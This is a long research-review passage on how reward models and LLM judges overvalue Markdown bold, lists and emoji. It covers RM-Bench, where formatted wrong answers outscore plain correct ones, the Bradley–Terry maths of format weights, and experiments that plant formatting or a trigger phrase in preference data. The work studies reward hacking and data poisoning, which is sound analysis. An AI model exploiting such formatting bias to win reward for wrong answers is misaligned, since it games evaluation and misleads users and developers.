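| Lists | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

These are average reward gaps in points, with 95% confidence intervals. On broad prompts, bold adds a little reward, lists add nothing measurable, and emoji reduce the reward by more than five times as much as bold adds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.39 corresponds to a 60% preference for the bold version, and a gap of −2.20 to a 10% preference for the version with emoji. The model also deducts 0.60 points for italics, so it doesn't reward emphasis in general. The signs for bold and emoji agree with FsfairX's win rates.

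The effect of lists depends heavily on the question. For how-to prompts, a list adds 2.30 points, which corresponds to a 91% preference. This is reasonable because numbered steps help readers follow instructions. An average over many topics can hide a strong preference on one topic. The choice of prompts may help explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues found an 89.5% preference for structured answers in Skywork-trained models, while the average gap for lists here is close to zero.

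For comparison, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also found that putting three spaces between words instead of one raised the reward by 0.41 points in one batch of prompts about politics, about as much as bold adds on broad prompts. Adding specific invented details to answers about made-up events raised it by 2.52 points, slightly more than a list adds to a how-to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged the same pairs, preferred the invented details only 15.6% of the time.

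The reward gap also varies a lot between pairs. If each broad prompt supplied one pair per rewriter, the interval for bold implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, more than four times the average gap. Bold would then lower the reward in a substantial minority of pairs. Some of that variation comes from incidental changes the rewriters made, which simply deleting the formatting avoids.

These gaps may also be smaller than those of other open reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that this model scores the correct response higher 86.5% of the time on the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the correct response is plainer or shorter than the incorrect one. Versions in the same series built on Qwen3 models do so only 54.8% to 70.1% of the time.

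### Formats that stand in for each other

Testing one format at a time can understate the value of formatting as a whole. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted formats from 18,537 responses and measured how much each deletion lowered the reward. Their reward model was small, built on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and trained on 3,000 preference pairs. The responses came from policies already trained against this reward model, so they were heavily formatted, averaging about 16 headers and bold phrases and 15 list markers.

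| Deleted from the response | Loss in standard deviations | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.174 | 0.38 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.485 | 1.05 |

Deleting both the bold headings and the list markers lowered the reward 2.4 times as much as the two separate deletions added together. Deleting either one alone had little effect because the other still made the response look organised. Zhang and colleagues deleted one format at a time, so responses that contained both bold and lists kept one of them. A win rate near 50% for lists could therefore come from a model that rewards structure but adds little for lists when a response already has bold headings.

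The separate losses are close to the Skywork model's gaps on broad prompts (0.39 for bold and 0.02 for lists). This may be a coincidence, since the two models don't share a scale and the deletions included headers.

How strongly a reward model favours formatting also depends on how much the response already contains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained copies of their reward model to give more or less reward for particular features. On responses from a policy that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, one copy gave list markers 2.0 points more than an otherwise similar control model, but only 0.5 points more on the heavily formatted responses.

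### Single examples from FsfairX

None of these studies gives an average gap for FsfairX, but *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports some individual gaps. Its method trains a language model to propose features that might explain why one response scored higher than another. A second language model then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, to test whether the rewards change as expected.

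In one example, where the question was what colour results from mixing red and blue, the reward model FsfairX gave −0.660 to an answer with numbered headings and −1.797 to a chatty paragraph with much the same content. Putting the paragraph into a "cleaner, more organized format" raised its reward by 1.102 points, nearly closing the gap. Removing that organisation from the higher-scoring answer lowered its reward by 1.855. In another example, about predators and prey, the reward from a different model, RM-Mistral-7B, rose by 1.211 points when the rewriter added bullet points or labels and fell by 0.781 when it removed them.

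These examples were chosen because the reward moved as expected in both directions, which happened for fewer than half of the explanations proposed for FsfairX. The edits also change more than formatting, since a "cleaner" answer may lose some chatty wording and labels can add information. The FsfairX example from Shinoda and colleagues is at the other extreme, with the formatted answer scoring less than 0.02 points higher. FsfairX's 95.5% win rate for bold could come from typical gaps of either size.

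## Can formatting outweigh a wrong answer?

With most open reward models, formatting often outweighs an error, although extra length usually contributes. When the correct answer is shorter or plainer than the incorrect one, many of these models pick the correct one no more than half the time. They do much better when the wrong answer is harmful than when it contains a factual, calculation or programming error.

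### How RM-Bench sets style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a correct and an incorrect response, covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with a factual error, and people checked both. For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used unit tests or known answers to find one correct and one incorrect solution. For safety, the incorrect response either refuses to answer a harmless question, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, or complies with a harmful request.

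These original responses are detailed and use Markdown. GPT-4o rewrote each one as detailed plain text and then as a short summary. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed plain text | Incorrect: detailed Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
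| **Correct: detailed plain text** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits. One that judged by style alone would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard.

The Markdown versions combine headings, bold text and lists, so the benchmark can't show whether any one of them caused an error. It doesn't test emoji.

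### What accuracy below 50% means

Suppose a reward model gives a correct response $c$ points more than an incorrect one in the same style, and gives the more elaborate style $s$ points more than the plainer one. If the two effects simply add, the correct response leads by

$$c + s \ \text{(Easy)}, \qquad c \ \text{(Normal)}, \qquad c - s \ \text{(Hard)}$$

On the Hard split, the incorrect response scores higher whenever $s$ is larger than $c$, so accuracy below 50% means this happened in most comparisons. The model may still be able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, since it can score 75% on Normal. A Hard score near 50% can likewise come from a preference for correct answers cancelled out by an equally strong preference for style, rather than from random guessing.

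Reward models sometimes score a correct answer only slightly above a wrong one. Liu and colleagues print three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat, scored by the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, gets 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the reward only to 4.47, so $c$ is 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its reward to 4.66, so $s$ is 0.19 and the wrong answer scores 0.18 higher than the correct one. The clause adds length and no markup, but a bonus for bold text would also put the wrong answer ahead if it were larger than 0.01.

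### Scores of unmodified reward models

*SteerRM* gives scores for six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, before any correction for style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8% | 73.4% | 47.5% |
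| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% |

The six models' ranking on Hard is the reverse of their ranking on Easy, while their Normal scores differ by only 2.5 percentage points. The models therefore seem about equally good at recognising correct answers, and differ mainly in how much they rely on style. They aren't fully independent, because QRM and URM are built on Skywork reward models.

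A much larger model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, does little better. Shinoda and colleagues report that it scores 92.76% on Easy, 79.69% on Normal and 52.40% on Hard. The Hard score is probably too high, because their average appears to count safety twice, once for each kind of safety prompt. Liu and colleagues weight the four domains equally, but the overall score that Shinoda and colleagues report for FsfairX, 71.33%, matches the original domain scores if safety has double weight. Reward models do best on safety, so this raises the average. FsfairX scores 49.82% on Hard in the newer paper and 43.3% in the original. With the original weighting, INF-ORM would also fall below 50% if it scored above about 62% on the Hard safety comparisons. The same calculation gives FsfairX about 76% on them.

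*Patterning in Practice* tests the effect of size more cleanly by comparing reward models of three sizes trained on the same Skywork preference pairs. Their Hard scores are 41.5% for Gemma 2 2B, 42.4% for Gemma 2 9B and 44.3% for Gemma 2 27B.

The training data seem to matter more. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the same base architecture as those six models but scores 86.5% on Hard, far above any score in the table. Its developers trained the series on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, and *Patterning in Practice* describes the series as the state of the art in robustness to length and formatting. The base model matters too, since the Qwen3 versions in the series score much lower.

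Different preference data can also make a model much worse. Liu and colleagues tested four 13B reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on a similar-sized sample from a different dataset. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 scored 87.0% on Easy, 54.2% on Normal and 15.5% on Hard, a pattern close to judging by style alone. The one trained on HH-RLHF, an older set of human preferences, scored 69.2%, 61.4% and 49.7%.

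Four of the 36 models in the paper's full results prefer the plainer response, scoring higher on Hard than on Easy. The clearest case among the stronger models is SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model trained with DPO, which scores 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard.

### Errors that formatting can hide

Results differ widely between the four domains, which an average over them doesn't show. *Patterning in Practice* reports results for its Gemma 2 9B reward model by type of prompt, averaged over five training runs.

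| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Harmful request, should refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Harmless request, should answer | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |

A response that gives harmful help almost never wins because of an elaborate style, but when the error is in a calculation, the more elaborate wrong answer wins nearly four times in five. The Normal scores suggest that this model's preference for correct solutions in mathematics and code is weak enough for a modest style bonus to decide the outcome. Even with style held equal, it scores the correct solution higher in only 60.6% of the mathematics comparisons and 52.2% of the code comparisons.

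Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues report Hard scores of 33.9% for chat, 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code, and an overall Hard score of 46.6%. The overall score is that high only because the model scores about 93% on safety.

### Separating markup from length

Two of the three Hard pairings set a short correct answer against a detailed incorrect one, so length alone could explain those failures. The remaining pairing, detailed plain text against detailed Markdown, comes closest to isolating formatting. But the two responses still differ in length, as the average token counts show. (A token is a word or part of a word, and Markdown symbols count as tokens too.)

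| Domain | Correct, detailed plain text | Incorrect, detailed Markdown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 351 | 489 | +39% |
| Safety | 172 | 438 | +155% |
| Mathematics | 500 | 720 | +44% |
| Code | 628 | 658 | +5% |

Asterisks and number signs can't account for most of the length difference in safety, so GPT-4o must have cut content when it removed the markup. In the printed Schrödinger example, the Markdown answer describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, while the plain-text answer leaves them out. Chat has a second problem: the incorrect responses are about 16% longer than the correct ones even in the same style. The lengths are close only in code, where the printed Markdown example adds comments to the program.

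The tables in Liu and colleagues' paper average the three Hard pairings, but that average limits how high each accuracy can be. FsfairX scores 18.58% on Hard chat comparisons, so its three accuracies add up to 55.74%, and none can be higher than that. Errors on the Easy split likewise set a minimum accuracy for the opposite pairing, in which the correct answer has the Markdown.

| Reward model, chat prompts | Correct plain text beats incorrect Markdown | Correct Markdown beats incorrect plain text |
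|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | at most 56% | at least 80% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | at most 38% | at least 81% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | at most 32% | at least 80% |

For RM-Mistral-7B, moving the Markdown from the correct answer to the incorrect one lowers accuracy by at least 43 percentage points. The wrong Markdown answer then scores higher than the right plain one in at least 62% of comparisons. Eight of the 36 models have Hard chat scores so low that they must score the wrong answer higher in more than half of such comparisons.

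These limits include the effect of the extra length. Markup does have some effect apart from length, since suppressing internal features that respond to Markdown raised the Hard scores of all six models in *SteerRM*.

The chat results also come from few prompts. Liu and colleagues give the number as both 183 and 129. Their percentages fit 183, but *AdaJudge* (2026) gives a total of about 1,330 prompts for the benchmark, which fits 129.

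### Two rankings that GPT-4 reversed

Zhang and colleagues print two cases in which GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, then ranked a formatted version of A above B.

In the first example, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers use the tangent function and correctly arrive at 148.51 metres. The researchers consider B slightly more rigorous because it labels its variables and uses more formal notation, but adding bold text to A was enough to put it first. Since both answers are correct, this example doesn't show formatting outweighing a wrong answer, and a reader who doesn't need the formal notation might reasonably prefer A.

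The second question is what the last word spoken at the end of the world will be, and who will say it. Answer A imagines five scenarios, including one in which a scientist says "Oops", while answer B discusses the Book of Revelation and Dostoevsky. GPT-4 moved A ahead of B once A had bold labels and a numbered list. The question has no correct answer, and numbering suits five separate scenarios. The formatted version also omits the original's sentence explaining who says "Oops" and why, so the two versions differ in more than format.

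These examples show that formatting can change GPT-4's choice between two acceptable answers, but not how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues selected them as illustrations and don't report how many comparisons they examined. They also don't report whether the rankings stayed the same when the answers appeared in a different order, which matters because language models used as judges tend to favour the answer they see first.

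One of the two answers from Shinoda and colleagues that FsfairX scored almost equally is false. Both answers explain why leaves change colour in autumn. One correctly says that chlorophyll fades and reveals other pigments. The other falsely claims that trees release a special "autumn hormone", yet it scored slightly higher. It has bold text, but it is also longer, has more paragraphs and opens with an enthusiastic "Sure!", so the bold may not have been decisive.

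### Why RewardBench could miss the problem

RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, also measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. But Liu and colleagues point out that the two responses typically come from different language models, one strong and one weak. A reward model can then do well by recognising the stronger model's style.

The benchmark also contains very few pairs that would expose a preference for bold text. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs in which only one response uses bold.

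| RewardBench category | Bold only in the preferred response | Bold only in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.44% | 0.00% |
| Chat Hard | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Safety | 0.47% | 0.04% |
| Reasoning | 0.05% | 0.00% |

Favouring bold can lower a reward model's score only on the pairs in the last column. Choosing the bold response in all of them would lower the score by at most 0.13 percentage points in any category, and not at all in Chat.

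In Shinoda and colleagues' RewardBench test set, every accuracy reported for pairs where the rejected response has more bold text is either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that there may be only three such pairs. That would be too few to show much about whether formatting can outweigh a wrong answer.

Lists are more common. In Safety, 8.36% of pairs have a list only in the rejected response and 3.68% only in the preferred one, probably because harmful instructions often come as numbered steps and refusals don't. But if reward models behave as they do on RM-Bench, formatting is least likely to change the result in these pairs. In Reasoning, where errors are harder to spot, only 0.31% of pairs have a list only in the rejected response.

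A model can score very well on RewardBench and still prefer well-formatted errors. INF-ORM scores 96.60% on the RewardBench test set that Shinoda and colleagues use, but 52.40% on the Hard split of RM-Bench.

RM-Bench may also be better than RewardBench at predicting how well a policy performs after training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models' scores on each benchmark with the performance of policies trained on those models, in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, and four reward models are too few to settle which benchmark predicts better.

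## How can a format found in few labels earn a large reward?

The reward a format earns depends much more on how often it wins discordant pairs, where only one answer uses it, than on how many such pairs there are. In the simplest Bradley–Terry model, a format that wins three quarters of these pairs earns the same reward whether they make up 1% of the data or half of it, though the reward is less certain when they are rare. A reward model can also credit formatting for the quality of the answers it appears in, because the model can detect asterisks far more reliably than it can judge whether an answer is right.

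### A model with one feature

Suppose a reward model's only input is whether a response has bold text. It scores the response $w$ if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so $w$ is the reward gap between the bold and plain versions of any response. Training finds the $w$ that minimises the loss over $N$ preference pairs. Labellers chose the bold response in $a$ of the discordant pairs and the plain one in $b$.

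| Pair | Number | Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen response has bold | $a$ | $w$ | $\ln(1+e^{-w})$ |
| Only the rejected response has bold | $b$ | $-w$ | $\ln(1+e^{w})$ |
| Both have bold, or neither does | $N-a-b$ | $0$ | $\ln 2$ |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. That is why the pairs in the last row have no influence. If both responses have bold text, $w$ cancels out, and if neither does, it never appears. The loss on these pairs is the same whatever the weight, which leaves

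$$L(w) = a\ln(1+e^{-w}) + b\ln(1+e^{w}) + \text{constant}$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero. Since $\sigma(w)/\sigma(-w) = e^{w}$, this gives

$$b\,\sigma(w) = a\,\sigma(-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{w} = \frac{a}{b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \ln\frac{a}{b}$$

The weight doesn't depend on the total number of pairs. If the bold response wins as often as it loses, the weight is zero. If it wins three times as often as it loses, the weight is 1.10, and if it wins nine times as often, the weight is 2.20. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1.10 gives a 75% preference for the bold response, the same as its win rate in the labels.

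In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs from the first section, bold won 30 discordant pairs and lost 10, so its weight is ln(30/10), or 1.10. Lists won 130 and lost 110, so their weight is 0.17. Bold therefore earns more than six times as much reward as lists, even though lists appeared in eight times as many chosen responses.

### What rarity changes

Fewer discordant pairs make the weight less precise. Its standard error is approximately

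$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

The table keeps the three-to-one split and changes only the number of discordant pairs.

| Discordant pairs, won / lost | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1 | 1.10 | −1.16 to 3.36 |
| 30 / 10 | 1.10 | 0.38 to 1.81 |
| 300 / 100 | 1.10 | 0.87 to 1.32 |
| 3,000 / 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

With only four pairs, the interval is approximate, but it shows that a very rare format can get a large reward or penalty by chance.

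Rarity can also slow learning. The formula gives the weight that minimises the loss, but training may stop before reaching it. When $w$ is zero, the slope of the average loss is $-(a-b)/2N$. The fraction $(a-b)/N$ is the prevalence gap, because pairs with the format in both responses add equally to both prevalences. A small prevalence gap therefore makes the weight grow slowly at first, even if the ratio of $a$ to $b$ would eventually make it large.

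If the formatted response never loses, $b$ is zero and a larger $w$ always lowers the loss, so the weight grows until training stops. The growth slows because each pair pushes the weight up in proportion to $\sigma(-w)$, which is 0.5 at a weight of 0, 0.12 at a weight of 2 and 0.007 at a weight of 5.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use an extreme case to show how badly a single comparison can mislead. Of three possible responses, the first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first response has a 27% chance of losing that one comparison. Whichever response wins, the best-fitting reward gap between the two is infinite. If the third wins, a policy trained to maximise the fitted reward without any limit would choose it, even though its true reward is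 0.

That example concerns the reward of a whole response, but a format with only one discordant pair has the same problem. The problem soon becomes unlikely as the number of pairs grows. If labellers choose a format 75% of the time, there is a 32% chance that four discordant pairs all go the same way, and a 6% chance that ten do. In a large dataset, even a format that appears in 1% of responses usually has thousands of discordant pairs and loses some of them.

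### Bold text in FsfairX's training data

Bold text appears in 2.40% of chosen and 1.74% of rejected responses in RLHFlow-Preference-700K, the dataset on which FsfairX was trained. To find the weight, one also needs the percentage of pairs with bold on both sides, here called $s$:

$$w = \ln\frac{2.40 - s}{1.74 - s}$$

| Pairs with bold on both sides | Discordant pairs, won / lost | Label win rate | Weight |
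|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16,800 / 12,180 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 1.0% | 9,800 / 5,180 | 65% | 0.64 |
| 1.5% | 6,300 / 1,680 | 79% | 1.32 |
| 1.7% | 4,900 / 280 | 95% | 2.86 |

The two prevalences are the same in every row, but the weight is nine times as large in the last row as in the first, so prevalence alone doesn't determine the weight. Sampling error is far smaller than this difference, with a 95% margin of about ±0.02 in the first row and ±0.12 in the last. Bold appears in a small percentage of this dataset, but in enough pairs to measure its weight precisely.

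If bold text appeared independently in the two responses, only 0.04% of pairs would have it in both, and the weight would be 0.33. The real overlap is probably higher, because some prompts, such as a request for a study guide, are likely to get bold headings from any model. Without a count of the overlap, the weight could be any value from 0.32 up.

The same calculation gives lists a weight of at least 0.33, almost the same minimum as bold. It gives emoji a weight of −0.22 or lower, so the minimum penalty for emoji is about two thirds the size of the minimum bonus for bold.

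A developer would hardly notice the model learning to favour bold text. If no pair has bold text in both responses, a rule that picks the bold response when there is one and guesses otherwise would be right 50.3% of the time. Learning the 0.32 weight lowers the average loss by about 0.0005. These improvements are tiny because so few pairs contain bold text, but any response with bold text gets the full 0.32 points.

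### When better answers also have more formatting

The formula credits bold text with everything that comes with it, including any advantage of the models that use it most.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which training can give weight to a feature that labellers don't care about, and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. In the first, the feature is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, so it predicts the winner directly. In the second, differences in the feature are correlated with differences in quality, so the feature picks up some of quality's power to predict the label. Both depend on the kind of data developers collect, so adding more pairs of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the unwanted weight.

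The proof concerns DPO and a simplified policy with one weight per feature. DPO's loss has the same form as a reward model's, but uses the difference between two implicit rewards instead of the difference between two scores. The reasoning therefore also applies to a Bradley–Terry model with one weight per feature, but it describes a large neural network less exactly.

An invented example shows how much credit a reward model can give a format. In 100 discordant pairs, the bold answer is better 70 times and the plain answer 30 times. Labellers ignore bold and choose the better answer 90% of the time, so they choose 66 bold answers, 63 because they were better and 3 by mistake. The table gives the weight for bold when the reward model can also estimate which answer is better.

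| How often the reward model recognises the better answer | Weight for bold |
|---|---|
| It has no information about quality | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 |

A model that recognises the better answer four times in five still gives bold more than 80% of the weight it would if it could not detect quality at all, because bold remains useful evidence whenever the model's judgement might be wrong. Using 100,000 such pairs would leave all four weights unchanged. They would fall only if the model judged quality better or if bold no longer accompanied better answers in the data.

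Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *RRM*. They divide the causes of a label into a signal that depends on the prompt, such as whether a response answers the question, and artefacts that don't, such as bold text or length. In the extreme case, where the two are perfectly correlated in the training data, a model that rewards the artefact can fit the labels as well as one that rewards the signal, so ordinary training can't determine whether labellers preferred bold text or good answers.

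Real datasets are less extreme than the example, but reward models do have trouble recognising quality. On RM-Bench, the six Llama-based reward models described earlier preferred the correct answer in only about three quarters of comparisons, even when both answers had the same style. By the same logic as in the example, such models could learn to give formatting much of the reward that quality should earn.

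### Where reward models detect formatting

A reward model needs some knowledge of biology to reject the "autumn hormone" in the earlier example, but it can detect the bold text just by registering the asterisks. Two studies of reward models' internals suggest that they detect it very early in processing.

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. Early layers mostly handle individual tokens and local patterns, and later ones increasingly handle meaning. *SteerRM* used sparse autoencoders to look for formatting features. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and then a plain version of each with only the markup removed. The researchers ranked features by how much more strongly, and how consistently, they responded to the Markdown version. Most of the top 100 were in layers 1 to 3 of a 32-layer network.

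The search covered only layers 0 to 9 because the autoencoders, which came from the original Llama 3.1 8B language model, no longer reproduced the reward models' activity well beyond layer 9. Within that range, the study found that format features cluster in the earliest layers, but it did not test whether later layers contain others.

Shinoda and colleagues searched every layer of FsfairX and of GRM, a smaller reward model built on Gemma 2. For each neuron, they calculated the rank correlation between its activity at the last token and the number of asterisk pairs in the response. They did the same for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the overlap in wording between prompt and response. Here too, the neurons with the strongest correlations were mostly in the early layers. The one exception was overlap in FsfairX. The researchers suggest this may come from summarisation data,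 where good responses reuse words from the prompt.

This second study makes it less likely that *SteerRM* identified early layers only because it examined no others. But the second study's evidence is correlational, and a neuron that tracks length would also correlate with bold text if longer responses contain more of it. Its 500 examples came from RewardBench, where bold text is scarce. It also measured activity only at the last token, so it would miss neurons that respond at the asterisks but are inactive by the last token.

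Shinoda and colleagues did not examine lists, and *SteerRM* did not separate lists from headings and bold text. Neither study covers emoji. Emoji are also literal characters in the text, so a model could plausibly detect them just as early, but this is untested.

*SteerRM* uses autoencoders trained on the original language model, and their features also respond to Markdown inside the reward models. The ability to detect markup must therefore largely predate the preference training. The reward model only has to use the 2.40% of chosen responses that contain bold text to learn how much its existing signal for bold should count, which is close to fitting a single weight.

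### Planting a format in the training data

If training only has to adjust an existing signal, a small number of pairs should be enough to change a model's preference. To test this, Zhang and colleagues sampled two pairs for each UltraFeedback prompt and removed every pair in which either response contained bold text or a list, which left 71,600. They then added pairs made from two versions of the same response, where the chosen version had bold text or a list and the rejected version did not. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on the mixture for one pass and tested it on 200 counterfactual pairs for each format.

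The paper gives the doses as 0.14%, 0.35%, 0.70% and 1.40%, which come to about 100, 251, 501 and 1,002 pairs for a base of 71,600. These are so close to round numbers that the researchers almost certainly added 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs.

| Pairs added | Share of base | Win rate for bold, after adding bold pairs | Win rate for lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
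| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The 500 pairs averaged fewer than one per 128-pair training batch, yet they raised the win rate for bold by 30.5 percentage points. For lists, the first 100 pairs raised the win rate by 20.5 points, and the next 900 added only 8 more.

The exact shape of the two curves is less certain. With 200 test pairs, each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points, and the paper reports one figure per dose without showing how much results vary between training runs. The rise in bold's win rate from 57.5% to 61.0% could be chance, but the rise to 88.0% and the first jump for lists are too large to be chance.

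The win rate for lists may rise sooner because deleting a list changes more of the text than deleting bold does, which gives the model several differences to learn from. But bold overtakes lists at 500 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues found that bold tended to dominate when they added both formats in equal numbers. They therefore used about 500 bold pairs and 1,000 list pairs in the combined version, which had win rates of 83.0% for bold and 80.0% for lists.

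These results fit the case in which $b$ is zero. Fully minimising the loss would drive the weight to infinity with either 100 or 1,000 unanimous pairs, so the number of pairs wouldn't matter. It matters here because training stopped after one pass, during which more pairs pushed the weight further.

The experiment makes the format easier to learn than ordinary data would. Labellers are never unanimous about formatting. If bold won 58% of discordant pairs, about 3,100 of them would be needed to give the same surplus of wins over losses as 500 unanimous pairs. The planted pairs also have the same content on both sides, so only the format can explain the label, whereas in ordinary pairs the content usually differs and can explain some of the choice. The researchers also made the test pairs by the same procedure, so the model was tested on the same kind of difference it was trained on.

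The amount of planted data is realistic, however. Adding 0.70% of pairs in which only the chosen response has bold creates a prevalence gap of about 0.70 percentage points, close to the 0.66-point gap for bold in RLHFlow-Preference-700K. In the one-feature model, the two datasets would push the weight up at almost the same rate at first. The push fades in the natural data as the weight approaches $\ln(a/b)$, but in the planted data it fades only as the model's predicted probability for the chosen response approaches 1. The natural dataset is also about ten times as large, which gives the weight more time to grow.

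Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested a phrase instead of a format, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses (about 70,000) in the RLHFlow dataset. That is seven times the largest share that Zhang and colleagues added. The phrase went into ordinary pairs, so the reward model could also learn from real differences in content. Their model, built on Gemma 2 9B, compares two responses directly, so the formula for $w$ applies to it only loosely.

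To test the models, Liu, Xiong and colleagues generated 8 or 64 responses to each prompt, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of them, and had each reward model pick the best. With the phrase in 5% of responses, a model that ignored it would pick a marked response about 5% of the time, while a model that always preferred it would pick one 34% of the time from 8 responses and 96% of the time from 64. They found that the phrase influenced the ordinary reward model's choices more than those of a model trained on data designed to cancel such artefacts.

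An experiment with emoji comes closer to natural labels, because the preferred response doesn't always have more emoji. Moya, Matlia and colleagues took pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, and always labelled the safe response as preferred. They inserted different numbers of one emoji into the two responses, usually more into the safe one. They used DPO to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and tested it on pairs in which the safe response usually had fewer emoji.

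The labels depended entirely on safety, so the switch would not have affected a model that had learned to score only safety. But even after training that included 500 randomly selected corrective pairs, the model favoured the safe response only 59.3% of the time. On RM-Bench, by contrast, an elaborate style almost never made a harmful response win. The model here was much smaller, and emoji counts differed throughout its training data, so the result is better evidence of how a model can learn to reward a format that accompanies quality than of how often emoji would override safety in a typical reward model.

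## Do reward models exaggerate the labels or repeat them?

For lists, reward models seem to repeat a preference that people have. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and four reward models compare the same pairs of answers, and both groups preferred the more structured answer about equally often. There appear to be no comparable human judgements for bold text or emoji, so the question remains open for those formats. However, reward models score emoji so differently from one another that some of them must not match people's preferences.

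A reward model exaggerates the labels if training turns a mild preference for a format into a strong one. It repeats them if people like the format as much as the model does when two answers have the same content. Ordinary preference data hides how much people like a format because the answers also differ in other ways, so in both cases the model would favour the format more often than the labels do. In a sample of the Skywork training data, labellers chose the list in 65.5% of discordant pairs, where only one answer had a list. The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of counterfactual pairs, where only the format was meant to differ. The gap is consistent with exaggeration, but a model that had learned the labellers' taste exactly could also produce it.

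### People and reward models on the same pairs

The four reward models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same version of the Skywork data. To test them on structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer each one. They used RATE, the double-rewrite method, to produce a more structured version and a plainer version of each answer.

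Three workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, judged each pair. Each worker picked one answer or declared a tie, and wrote a short reason. Nobody could judge more than three pairs, so the 300 judgements on structure came from at least 100 people. The majority vote counted as the human preference.

The study uses two measures:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0), \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0) - h_i\,\big|$$

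Here $\Delta_i$ is the reward gap in pair $i$, $\mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0)$ is 1 if the structured answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is 1 if most annotators preferred the structured answer and 0 otherwise. Skew is therefore the counterfactual win rate with no credit for ties. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the majority disagree. If a model and the annotators each preferred the structured answer in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skews would be equal and miscalibration would be 100%.

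The researchers ran the same comparison for other features, including length and jargon.

| Feature | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
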